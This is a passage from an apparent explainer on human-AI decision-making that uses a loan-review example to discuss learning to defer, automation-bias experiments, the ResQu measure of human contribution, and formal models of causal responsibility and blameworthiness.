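errors, which is 40 if her rate is 10% but only 10 if it is 25%. With the cost of referrals included, the total loss is 74, barely better than the AI alone. So the impressive result depended on assuming that the files the software finds hard are no harder than usual for her.

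The manager might not see the problem in her record. If she errs on 25% of the 200 uncertain cases and 6.25% of the 800 confident ones, she makes 50 + 50 = 100 errors in 1,000 cases, so her overall error rate is still 10%.

An experiment with wildlife photographs suggests that the pessimistic row can be realistic. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and built a system that referred about 1% of them to a person to decide whether they showed an animal. They showed 198 online participants 80 of the referred pictures, half of which the model had misclassified. When participants could not see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The individual volunteers who originally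 labelled the collection had been right about 96% of the time.

The people and the model had the same images, though, and a distant animal in the grass is hard for anyone to see. The lender's reviewer, by contrast, can phone an applicant's employer. The more she relies on information the software lacks, the less reason there is to expect her to fail on the same files as the software.

### From a threshold to learning to defer

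The simplest deferral rule is a confidence threshold, which researchers have studied as "rejection learning" since Chow's work in the 1950s. The designer sets a fixed penalty for each referral, and the machine decides only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 1 minus that penalty. The rule uses no information about the person who receives the case.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that this approach is a special case of a more general one they called learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss may vary from case to case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment, so a threshold would pass those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

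Suppose 100 of the lender's 200 uncertain cases come from self-employed applicants, on whom the reviewer errs 10% of the time, and the other 100 from people with foreign bank records, on whom she errs 40% of the time. Her average is 25%, as in the last row of the table, and the software errs on 30% of each group. A threshold refers all 200 cases to her and leaves 66 errors. A rule that takes account of her strengths refers only the self-employed applicants, which leaves 16 + 10 + 30 = 56 errors and halves her workload.

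Madras and colleagues tested the idea by predicting reoffending from the records of criminal defendants. They simulated a decision-maker who had extra information, but made it unreliable about younger defendants by flipping 30% of its predictions for that group. The software that learned to defer referred more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones to the decision-maker. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model. In another test the simulated decision-maker was biased, and the software partly offset the bias by referring the two racial groups at different rates. A lender that did the same would give some groups of applicants less access to a person.

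To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "refer" as one more possible answer. Each training example contains an application, the correct decision and what the reviewer decided. Training raises the score for the correct decision and, if the reviewer was right, also raises the score for "refer". On a new application, the system chooses the answer with the highest score. A lender would struggle to supply the correct decisions, because it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

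Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the rejector together. Suppose a simple model cannot fit both salaried and self-employed applicants well, and the reviewer is excellent with the self-employed. If the lender trains the classifier alone, it will be fitted to both groups at once and may suit neither. If the lender trains the two together, the classifier can be fitted mainly to salaried applicants, and the rejector can send the self-employed to the reviewer.

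*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues that joint training is unsuitable for real organisations because the classifier ends up worst on the cases it expects to refer. When a lender's reviewer is on holiday, the classifier has to decide applications it never learned to judge. The lender therefore has to choose between a system that performs better on normal days and one that still works when people are away. The second seems safer for any lender whose staffing varies.

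### Queues, fatigue and teams

The basic formula assumes one person who can take any number of cases and always performs equally well. Alves and colleagues dropped the assumption of a single person with unlimited capacity. One model in their system estimates how likely each member of a team is to judge a given case correctly, and a second program then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors within each person's workload limit. The system can learn from past cases that only one person reviewed, whereas earlier methods needed everyone's opinion on every case. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Alves and colleagues criticise earlier simulations for using experts who are perfect on some categories and guess on the rest, and they made their own simulated analysts' errors depend on the details of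 each case.

A fixed workload limit does not capture the effect of a backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model the reviewers as a queue, so that each referral also delays the cases behind it. Their best rule refers a case if the machine's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

1 − M/c_e

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of one more referral, including the congestion it causes later. Say a wrong letter costs 100 and a review costs 10. With an empty queue and no knock-on delay, the software refers anything on which its accuracy is below 90%. If a long queue adds 25 to the cost of a referral, the cut-off falls to 65%. The lender's uncertain applications, on which the software is right 70% of the time, would go to the reviewer on a quiet Monday but not on a busy Friday. This may be efficient, but two identical applicants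 would get different treatment because of the length of a queue. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right, so their rule takes account of how busy reviewers are but not how good they are.

Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right and refers fewer cases to that person when performance drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in three tasks. All three used simulated experts, although one simulation followed the declining accuracy of real annotators. The system needs someone to check the reviewer's decisions soon after she makes them. The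 paper tests the system with late, wrong and missing checks, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Adding more experts can make the classifier itself worse, because training also has to work out which expert to trust, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt*. Their remedy is to pick out one reliable expert for training, which brings the problem close to the single-expert case. New staff are a different problem because the lender has few of their decisions to learn from. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a shared model that takes a handful of a person's past decisions as input, so the lender does not have to train a separate model for each reviewer.

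### The errors nobody sees

In every version of the lender's deferral system, the software is confident but wrong about 16 applicants. The reviewer never sees their files, so she cannot correct those decisions, however well she handles her own 200 cases.

The lender may not know that there are 16 hidden errors. Saketos and colleagues point out that software which learns from its reviewers gets a checked answer only for the cases it refers. If it happens to get the first few files at some confidence level right, it stops referring files at that level, gets no more checked answers for them, and cannot discover that the early results were luck. To prevent this, their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the software's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn then grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the number of cases,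 so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same over time. If a recession doubled the error rate on confident cases, the lender would have 32 hidden errors and perhaps no new referrals through which to find them.

To measure the software's error rate on confident cases, the lender would need to check a random sample more slowly and accurately than the reviewer usually does, perhaps by having two people examine the complete file. In 40 confident cases, the software makes 0.8 errors on average and a reviewer with a 10% error rate makes 4. Most of their disagreements would therefore be her mistakes, and replacing the software's decisions with hers would add errors to the sample.

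### How people react to a referral

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral by combining the machine's decisions with decisions people made on their own. This assumes that people who know the machine has deferred a case to them will decide it as they would have without a machine. Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption by varying what they told participants about the deferred photographs. With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When told only that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, possibly because they inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy overall. When participants saw only the prediction and it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, worse than chance.

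This would suggest telling the lender's reviewer that the software was uncertain and hiding its score. But a study of clinicians found that telling people about a deferral can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases, based on real hospital records, of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to treat the patients. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. The clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six more with either all the predictions or a version that withheld the suspect ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

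When the AI's prediction was suspect, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the prediction lowered this to 50%, and withholding it raised it to 55%, which was not significantly different from 62%. However, clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% for those working alone. Rates of unnecessary treatment were about the same, at 41% and 40%.

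All the clinicians in the deferral group had confirmed on screen that a withheld prediction was not an opinion either way. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as "no diagnosis", or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so poor deferral choices do not explain the result. How clinicians would behave with real patients is less certain.

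The two studies differ in what the AI withheld. Bondi and colleagues' participants judged one question per picture, while the clinicians saw some predictions next to gaps where others should have been. A lender's screen could easily resemble the clinicians', with "identity: no concern", "income: no concern" and nothing beside "existing debts". The reviewer might take the gap to mean that the debts were fine. Each percentage point the display adds to her error rate on the 200 referred files means two more wrong letters, so the lender needs to measure that rate while she uses the actual screen.

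### Who answers for the remaining errors

Even if all the error rates are right, the objective only adds up mistakes. A more general version weights each mistake by how much it matters to the lender, who could count a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as an unpaid loan. But the formula still has no term for who must explain a mistake or for what anyone knew. What people knew would affect who is to blame for an error the software never flagged.

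Suppose the vendor improves the software until it errs on 10% of the uncertain cases, and the lender removes the reviewer. The software now makes 16 + 20 = 36 errors, as many as the original deferral system. If reviews cost anything, the new system has the lower loss. But nobody has read any of the files, whereas under the original system 20 of the 36 applicants with a wrong letter could ask the person who had read their file to explain her decision.

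## How much does the person contribute to the outcome?

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model (ResQu) measures the average share of the outcome that comes from the person alone. Counting mistakes doesn't measure this, because two lenders can send out the same number of wrong letters even if one lender's reviewer regularly overrules the software and the other's almost never does. An analyst can compute the ResQu measure before any harm happens, whereas the 1/(N+1) measure starts from a known result.

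### Uncertainty as a yardstick

ResQu uses entropy, which in information theory measures how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will nearly always be right. For a variable X with possible values x, the formula is

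H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has learned Y.

Let Z be what the whole system finally does, such as approving or refusing a loan. The person's causal responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

The automation variables are everything the software measured, inferred and recommended. The denominator is the uncertainty about the letter for someone who has seen none of these variables, and the numerator is the uncertainty for someone who has seen all of them. Douer and Meyer assume that no random noise arises inside the system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The score is 0 if the software's output fully determines every letter, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the letter at all.

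### Three reviewers with the same authority

Suppose the lender's software recommends approval for half of all applications, and the reviewer has the final word on every one. She departs from the recommendation equally often in both directions, so half of the letters are still approvals and H(Z) is 1 bit. Her score is then the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. If she departs from it in 5% of cases, the score is

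−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

| Share of recommendations she overrules | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

She has the same formal authority in all three rows, and the policy "a human makes the final decision" would be true of each. The score falls more slowly than the share of letters she changed because rare changes are hard to predict, and entropy gives unpredictable events a lot of weight.

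The reviewer with time for only 50 refused files a week scores much lower. If the lender refuses 1,000 of its 2,000 weekly applications, she makes an average of half a correction a week and scores about 0.003. If the manager let her open every refused file, she would make 10 corrections a week and score about 0.04.

### A weapon that asks before firing

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that detects objects, classifies each as a target or a harmless lookalike, and lets an operator decide whether to fire. They model it with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments distinguish signal from noise.

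The operator and the machine each observe a different property of the object, such as its appearance or its electromagnetic signature. Targets tend to give higher readings than lookalikes, but the bell curves of their readings overlap. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's detection sensitivity, written d′. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a d′ of 1 classifies 69% of objects correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 classifies 87%.

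The operator also needs a threshold, the reading above which she fires. The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how much worse it is to hit a civilian than to miss a target. A rational operator uses two thresholds, a low one for objects the machine labels as targets and a high one for the rest. The better the machine is, the further apart she should set them, and the less often her own reading will change the result.

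Douer and Meyer computed scores for a setting in which one object in five is a target and the operator and the designers agree on how bad each error is. The score then depends mainly on R, the machine's sensitivity divided by the operator's.

| Relative ability | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| R below 1/3 | Close to 1 |
| R = 1, both poor | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| R = 1, both good | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| R above 2 | Below 0.2 |
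| R above 3 | Close to 0 |

The two middle rows differ because a poor machine's advice adds little to what the operator already knows, even if she is no better than the machine.

The operator's score also depends on whether the machine is set to weigh errors as she does. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her score is below 0.1 when the two weightings match. It rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the weightings differ so much that the two thresholds (which Douer and Meyer express as likelihood ratios) are more than a factor of ten apart. Something similar could happen at the lender. If the vendor tuned the model to avoid unpaid loans and the reviewer cares more about wrongful refusals, she has good reason to overrule it often, even if it is better than she is at predicting who will repay.

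This is why Douer and Meyer conclude that people often contribute little even when they hold major functions. The operator decides on every shot, but her score is close to 0 when the machine is much better than she is. Her score is also the same whether the machine waits for her approval or fires unless she objects, as long as she has the same information and enough time to act, because the model does not represent the effort of acting or the passage of time.

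These results are calculations that use no data from real weapons. They show what follows if the machine is much better than the person at the same task. Douer and Meyer expect that to become common, but they also say people keep a significant share when they have information of their own. The lender's reviewer may be in that position, because they can phone an applicant's employer.

### How people behave with a better machine

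The weapon calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how closely real people fit that assumption. Sixty students in Tel Aviv acted as factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and a red or green light from a classification system, then accepted or rejected the item. Longer rectangles were more likely to be defective. Four items in ten were defective, and students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one.

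Douer and Meyer controlled how well students could tell good items from defective ones by changing how much the lengths of the two kinds overlapped. Each student worked through 100 items with a poor system (d′ = 1) and 100 with a good one (d′ = 2.3). The researchers compared the score of an ideal inspector with the score the students' choices produced, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

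| Student's own ability | System | Ideal score | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

In a further experiment, 30 students with poor ability worked with two good systems, one of which had an extreme threshold and flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. As the model predicts, students relied on this system much less than on the other. Their measured score was 0.85 with the extreme threshold, against an ideal of 0.73, and 0.43 with the ordinary good system, against the same ideal of 0.12 as before.

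Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the ideal and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that the model predicts behaviour. But scores can be highly correlated and still differ in size. The mismatch was largest when a weak person worked with a strong machine, the combination behind the argument that keeping a person in the loop achieves little. Students in that condition had almost four times the influence the model prescribes.

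The extra influence made performance worse. With the good system, the weaker students' combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light without looking at the rectangle. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability relative to the system's.

The students' sense of their contribution closely matched their measured scores, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. A reviewer's account of her influence may therefore mostly reflect her opinion of the software. The task was simple, and the students, mostly engineering undergraduates, learned immediately whether each answer was right. A lender's reviewer gets much less feedback and may never learn how good she or the software is.

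### How others judge the person's share

Managers and courts judge a reviewer's influence from the outside. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) repeated the inspection task with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student did the work while the other sat behind and watched. All the workers had poor ability. Their measured scores were 0.81 with the poor system and 0.49 with the good one, similar to the earlier results. The average response rates imply that they overruled the good system on about 15% of items, compared with about 1.5% for an ideal inspector. With the good system, they were right on about 81% of items, while the system alone would have been right on 87%.

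The workers rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one. The watchers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so their ratings depended less on how good the system was. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame users who were right to trust a machine.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2020) looked for this effect in an Israeli cheese factory. Each of the factory's 30 milk containers has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, because a short circuit can make a full container look empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can check first by leaving the control room and climbing a ladder, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750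 shekels.

Operators estimated that they could tell correctly, 90% of the time, whether a container was full. But the sensor is so reliable that when an operator doubts an alert, the chance that the container is empty is still 99.775%. The expected costs of his two options are

climbing up to check: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

flushing: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

The ideal operator therefore always flushes. His action follows from the alert every time, so his score is 0.

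The researchers then described to five people at the factory a case in which an operator obeys a false alert and ruins 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all considered the operator far more responsible, and the supervisor held him fully responsible. Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and to overlook their circumstances.

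The managers had a better argument than that comparison suggests. They said the operator should have consulted the supervisor, an option the calculation left out. By the factory's figures, a phone call about a doubtful alert would have been worthwhile if it cost less than about 11 shekels. A container of milk also usually lasts four hours, so an alert half an hour after a refill is more suspicious than most. The operator's score of 0 is based on an average over all alerts and a choice between two actions, so it doesn't show that the managers were wrong about this alert. Five people at one factory are also too few to show how common the managers' view is.

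More recent experiments suggest that people do adjust their judgements when a machine does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 out of 7, while their rating of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. However, the scenarios also described how much authority the person had, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had read. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found across three studies with 628 participants that blame depended on who had broken a norm, the human or the machine. A reviewer with a very low score could therefore still get most of the blame if people think she broke a norm.

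### Independence without quality

A higher score does not necessarily mean better human control. A reviewer who ignores the file and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, 1, because the software's recommendation doesn't help predict her decision. A lender could raise a passive reviewer's score from 0 to 0.29 by telling her to toss a coin for one file in ten, since she would then depart from the software in 5% of cases.

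A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0. She changes every letter, but anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what she will do.

A third case is more troubling because the reviewer does her job well. Suppose half of the applicants deserve a loan, and she decides every case without seeing the software's recommendation. She and the software are each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 9.5% of cases, so her ResQu score is 0.45, although she made every decision alone. ResQu counts their agreement as the machine's contribution, but two good judges of the same applicants will mostly agree whether or not one copies the other.

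*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) divides the credit the other way. It measures a person's contribution to an AI-written text as the information that the text shares with the person's input, divided by all the information in the text. If we treated the reviewer's final click as the input, this ratio would be 1 for all three reviewers with the final word, because the click determines the letter. ResQu gives them 0.72, 0.29 and 0.08. Both measures depend on a choice about who gets credit for what the person and the machine have in common, so neither is a neutral measure of the human share.

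Other researchers avoid relying on correlations. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) models the system as a set of equations and compares the action someone took with an alternative. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that share a space, such as cars on a road, and measures how much one agent's move reduces the moves available to another. A follow-up, *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), extends this to groups. This kind of measure suits traffic better than loan decisions, where the reviewer and the applicant are not competing for space.

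The rate at which a person overrules the machine has much the same weakness as ResQu. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. A rate of zero is harder to defend. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and attack software, an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. The ideal cheese-factory operator never overrules his machine, but if his only alternative is to climb the ladder, doing so occasionally would only cost the factory money. When the best reviewer would never intervene, a rate of zero reflects a problem with the job rather than the reviewer.

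### Changing behaviour and rare events

ResQu also needs probabilities that stay the same over time and that the analyst can estimate. Suppose the lender's reviewer overrules 20% of recommendations for six months, then grows used to the software and overrules only 1% for the next six. Her score falls from 0.72 to 0.08. An analyst who pooled the year's records would find a 10.5% overrule rate and compute a score of 0.48, which describes neither period. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it stabilizes.

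Low scores also take a lot of data to estimate. If the reviewer overrules 1% of recommendations, about 13% of 200-file samples will include none that she overruled, giving her a score of 0.

The model doesn't account for how long a person has to decide, or for work in which a person and an AI take turns and each step depends on the last. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg have begun to address the second gap in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, but they study how people judge responsibility rather than how much each party contributed.

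The score also doesn't reflect the stakes of each decision. A reviewer who departs from the software once in 10,000 applications scores about 0.0015, whether she corrected a trivial slip or stopped a fraud that would have ruined the lender. Some people are in the loop specifically to handle rare, high-stakes cases, and an average over mostly routine ones will make them seem to contribute almost nothing.

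### What a low score is evidence for

If a lender advertises that a person decides every application, a score of 0.08 is good evidence that the claim is misleading. Someone who saw only the software's recommendations could predict 99% of the letters. Douer and Meyer expect many such cases under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". They think organisations will add people who rely mostly on the software and so make little difference. They base this prediction on their model and did not measure any organisation's response to the law.

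A person can make little difference to the outcome, and so get a low score, for different reasons. The lender's reviewer may be clicking through files without reading them, or the manager may give her too little time to find errors. She may also have read every file carefully and agreed with excellent software, in which case a rational reviewer should get a low score. To tell these cases apart, the lender would have to look at what she read and how accurate she and the software were.

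The score also doesn't determine what a reviewer owes the applicants or whether she is liable. Her duty comes from her position and does not shrink when the vendor improves the model. Douer and Meyer worry that the law may hold people fully liable for outcomes they barely influenced, and they hope their measure can help identify such cases. But they also say it does not evaluate responsibility for a single past event. If a reviewer with a score of 0.08 misreads a payslip and therefore overrules a recommendation to approve a loan, the refusal is entirely her doing, even if she rarely departs from the software's recommendations.

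## How do formal models assign blame after a harm?

A ResQu score averages over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who is to blame for one of them. To assign that blame, an analyst has to work out what would have happened to the applicant if someone had acted differently. Analysts usually do this with a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others.

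### Equations for one refusal

Take the applicant whose age a clerk mistyped, and give the reviewer a gate role. Three variables describe his case, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- S: the software recommends a refusal
- R: the reviewer confirms it
- L: the refusal letter goes out

The equations are

S = A

R = 1 − C

L = S × R

where A is 1 if the recorded age is below 18, and C is 1 if the reviewer checks the photograph. The model takes A and C as given. Here A is 1 and C is 0, so S, R and L all equal 1.

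To find out what would have happened if she had objected, the analyst replaces her equation with R = 0 and keeps the other two. L becomes 0, so the refusal depended on her. Setting S to 0 also makes L 0, so the refusal depended on the software's recommendation too. Past files in which a reviewer objected may not show what would have happened here, because they may differ from this one in other ways.

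Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered anyway, so the test does not count her throw as a cause. A definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl solves this by letting the analyst hold other facts fixed, such as Billy not throwing. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's rock, so her throw counts as a cause. A reviewer who wrongly refuses an applicant is in Suzy's position if a colleague would have refused him in her absence.

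### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replaced this all-or-nothing definition with degrees of responsibility, the measure that Douer and Meyer describe. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other changes needed to make the action decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1. If she wins 11–0, five other supporters would have had to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each scores 1/6.

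When two reviewers both let a wrong refusal stand, each scores 1 if one objection would have stopped it and 1/2 if both would have had to object. The scores add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. When five reviewers decide by majority vote and all approve a loan that ruins the borrower, each scores 1/3. If a court charged each of them a third of a £9,000 loss, it would collect £15,000.

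The score also depends on which variables the analyst includes, so two honest experts could report different scores for the same harm. In another version of the story, Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model records only who threw, Suzy's score is 1/2, because the outcome depends on her throw only if Billy's is removed. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, her score is 1, provided the analyst allows for the possibility that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses.

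### What the reviewer believed

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame to account for what people knew. It averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each was. For example, suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

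A reviewer who confirms a refusal without opening the file may know only that 2% of refusals are mistakes. If this one is a mistake, her click has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the wrongful refusal. If it isn't, there is no wrongful refusal. Her degree of blame is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

If a colleague opened the same file, saw a grown man beside a child's age, became 95% sure of a mistake and still made the same click, their degree of blame would be 0.95.

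On these figures, the reviewer is less to blame if she doesn't open the file. The definition can avoid this result if we use the beliefs she should have had instead of the ones she did have, and it works with either. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor knew, his degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that he should have read about the side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make it high. Similarly, 0.95 seems right for the reviewer if the lender gave her time to open every file, but 0.02 seems fairer if she had time for 50 files and this was not one of them. The choice depends on what her job required and allowed, which the formula cannot determine.

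### The cost of acting otherwise

Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and say that moral judgements need both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives. They compare the action taken, a, with another one, b:

blameworthiness = [P(harm if a) − P(harm if b)] × [N − (cost of b − cost of a)] / N

The first bracket is how much more likely the harm was under the action taken than under the alternative, and it counts as 0 if the alternative would not have made the harm less likely. The rest of the formula reduces the blame only if the alternative had a higher cost in time, effort or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. For someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying himself,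 the first bracket is at its maximum, but the cost of the alternative removes most of the blame.

Suppose a warning on the screen tells the reviewer that a refusal has a 40% chance of being a mistake, and she confirms it anyway. Reading the file would have taken 2 more minutes and cut the chance of a wrong letter to 20%. Phoning the applicant would have taken 20 more minutes and cut it to 5%. With costs in minutes and N set to 60, the values are

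reading: 0.20 × 58/60 ≈ 0.19

phoning: 0.35 × 40/60 ≈ 0.23

so her blameworthiness is 0.23. If N is 25, phoning drops to 0.07 and reading to 0.18, so her blameworthiness is 0.18, and the complaint against her is now that she didn't read the file rather than that she didn't phone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. At the lender it also depends on the manager, whose targets determine what 20 minutes costs her.

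They define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action been unable to affect it. A reviewer who refuses an applicant out of spite intends the refusal, but one who clicks through the refusal to finish by five does not. The two reviewers are equally blameworthy if they had the same beliefs and the same alternatives at the same cost.

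### Dividing blame within a group

Suppose all twenty of the lender's reviewers notice that the model is refusing the wrong people, and the lender will suspend it only if at least five of them report the problem. Each reviewer expects the others to keep quiet, so she believes her own report would change nothing. Each one's blameworthiness is therefore close to 0, although together they could easily have stopped the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same difficulty with fishermen who jointly destroy their fish stocks.

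Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore assess the group's blame first. They compare what happened with what the members could have brought about by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordinating would have been burdensome. A group of reviewers who share an office would be much more blameworthy than a group who work for separate contractors and have never met.

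They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for sharing a joint gain or cost. Each member's share is the average of what that member adds to the groups he or she could join. Say that the reviewer, acting alone, could have lowered the chance of a wrong letter by 0.1. The manager alone could have lowered it by 0.2 by relaxing her quota, and the two together by 0.6, because she needed both the time and the will to use it. If coordination costs nothing, the shares are

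reviewer: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25

manager: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.35

which add up to the group's 0.6. Drawing on an older theorem, Friedenberg and Halpern show that no other method meets three conditions: it hands out all of the group's blame, it does not depend on people's names, and it never gives someone a smaller share for contributing more to every group.

Their own example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. All seven want it to pass, but five vote against it and it fails. One of the five thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that social pressure could raise those chances. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, hers would have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022,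 presumably because she could have put pressure on the others. Each figure depends on one member's beliefs, so adding the members' figures would not give the committee's total.

The method assumes that group blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a fixed amount of each. If he is right, the 0.25 and 0.35 above are more precise than the facts justify. These numbers also aren't shares of damages. Where defendants are jointly and severally liable, the injured party can recover the full amount from any one of them. Friedenberg and Halpern expect blameworthiness to matter more when that defendant tries to recover some of the money from the others.

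### Decisions in sequence

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each person only one action, but a loan review may take several steps, each of which responds to the last. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how the earlier definitions go wrong in such cases. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Halpern and Pearl's definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death because, if we hold the poisoned wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

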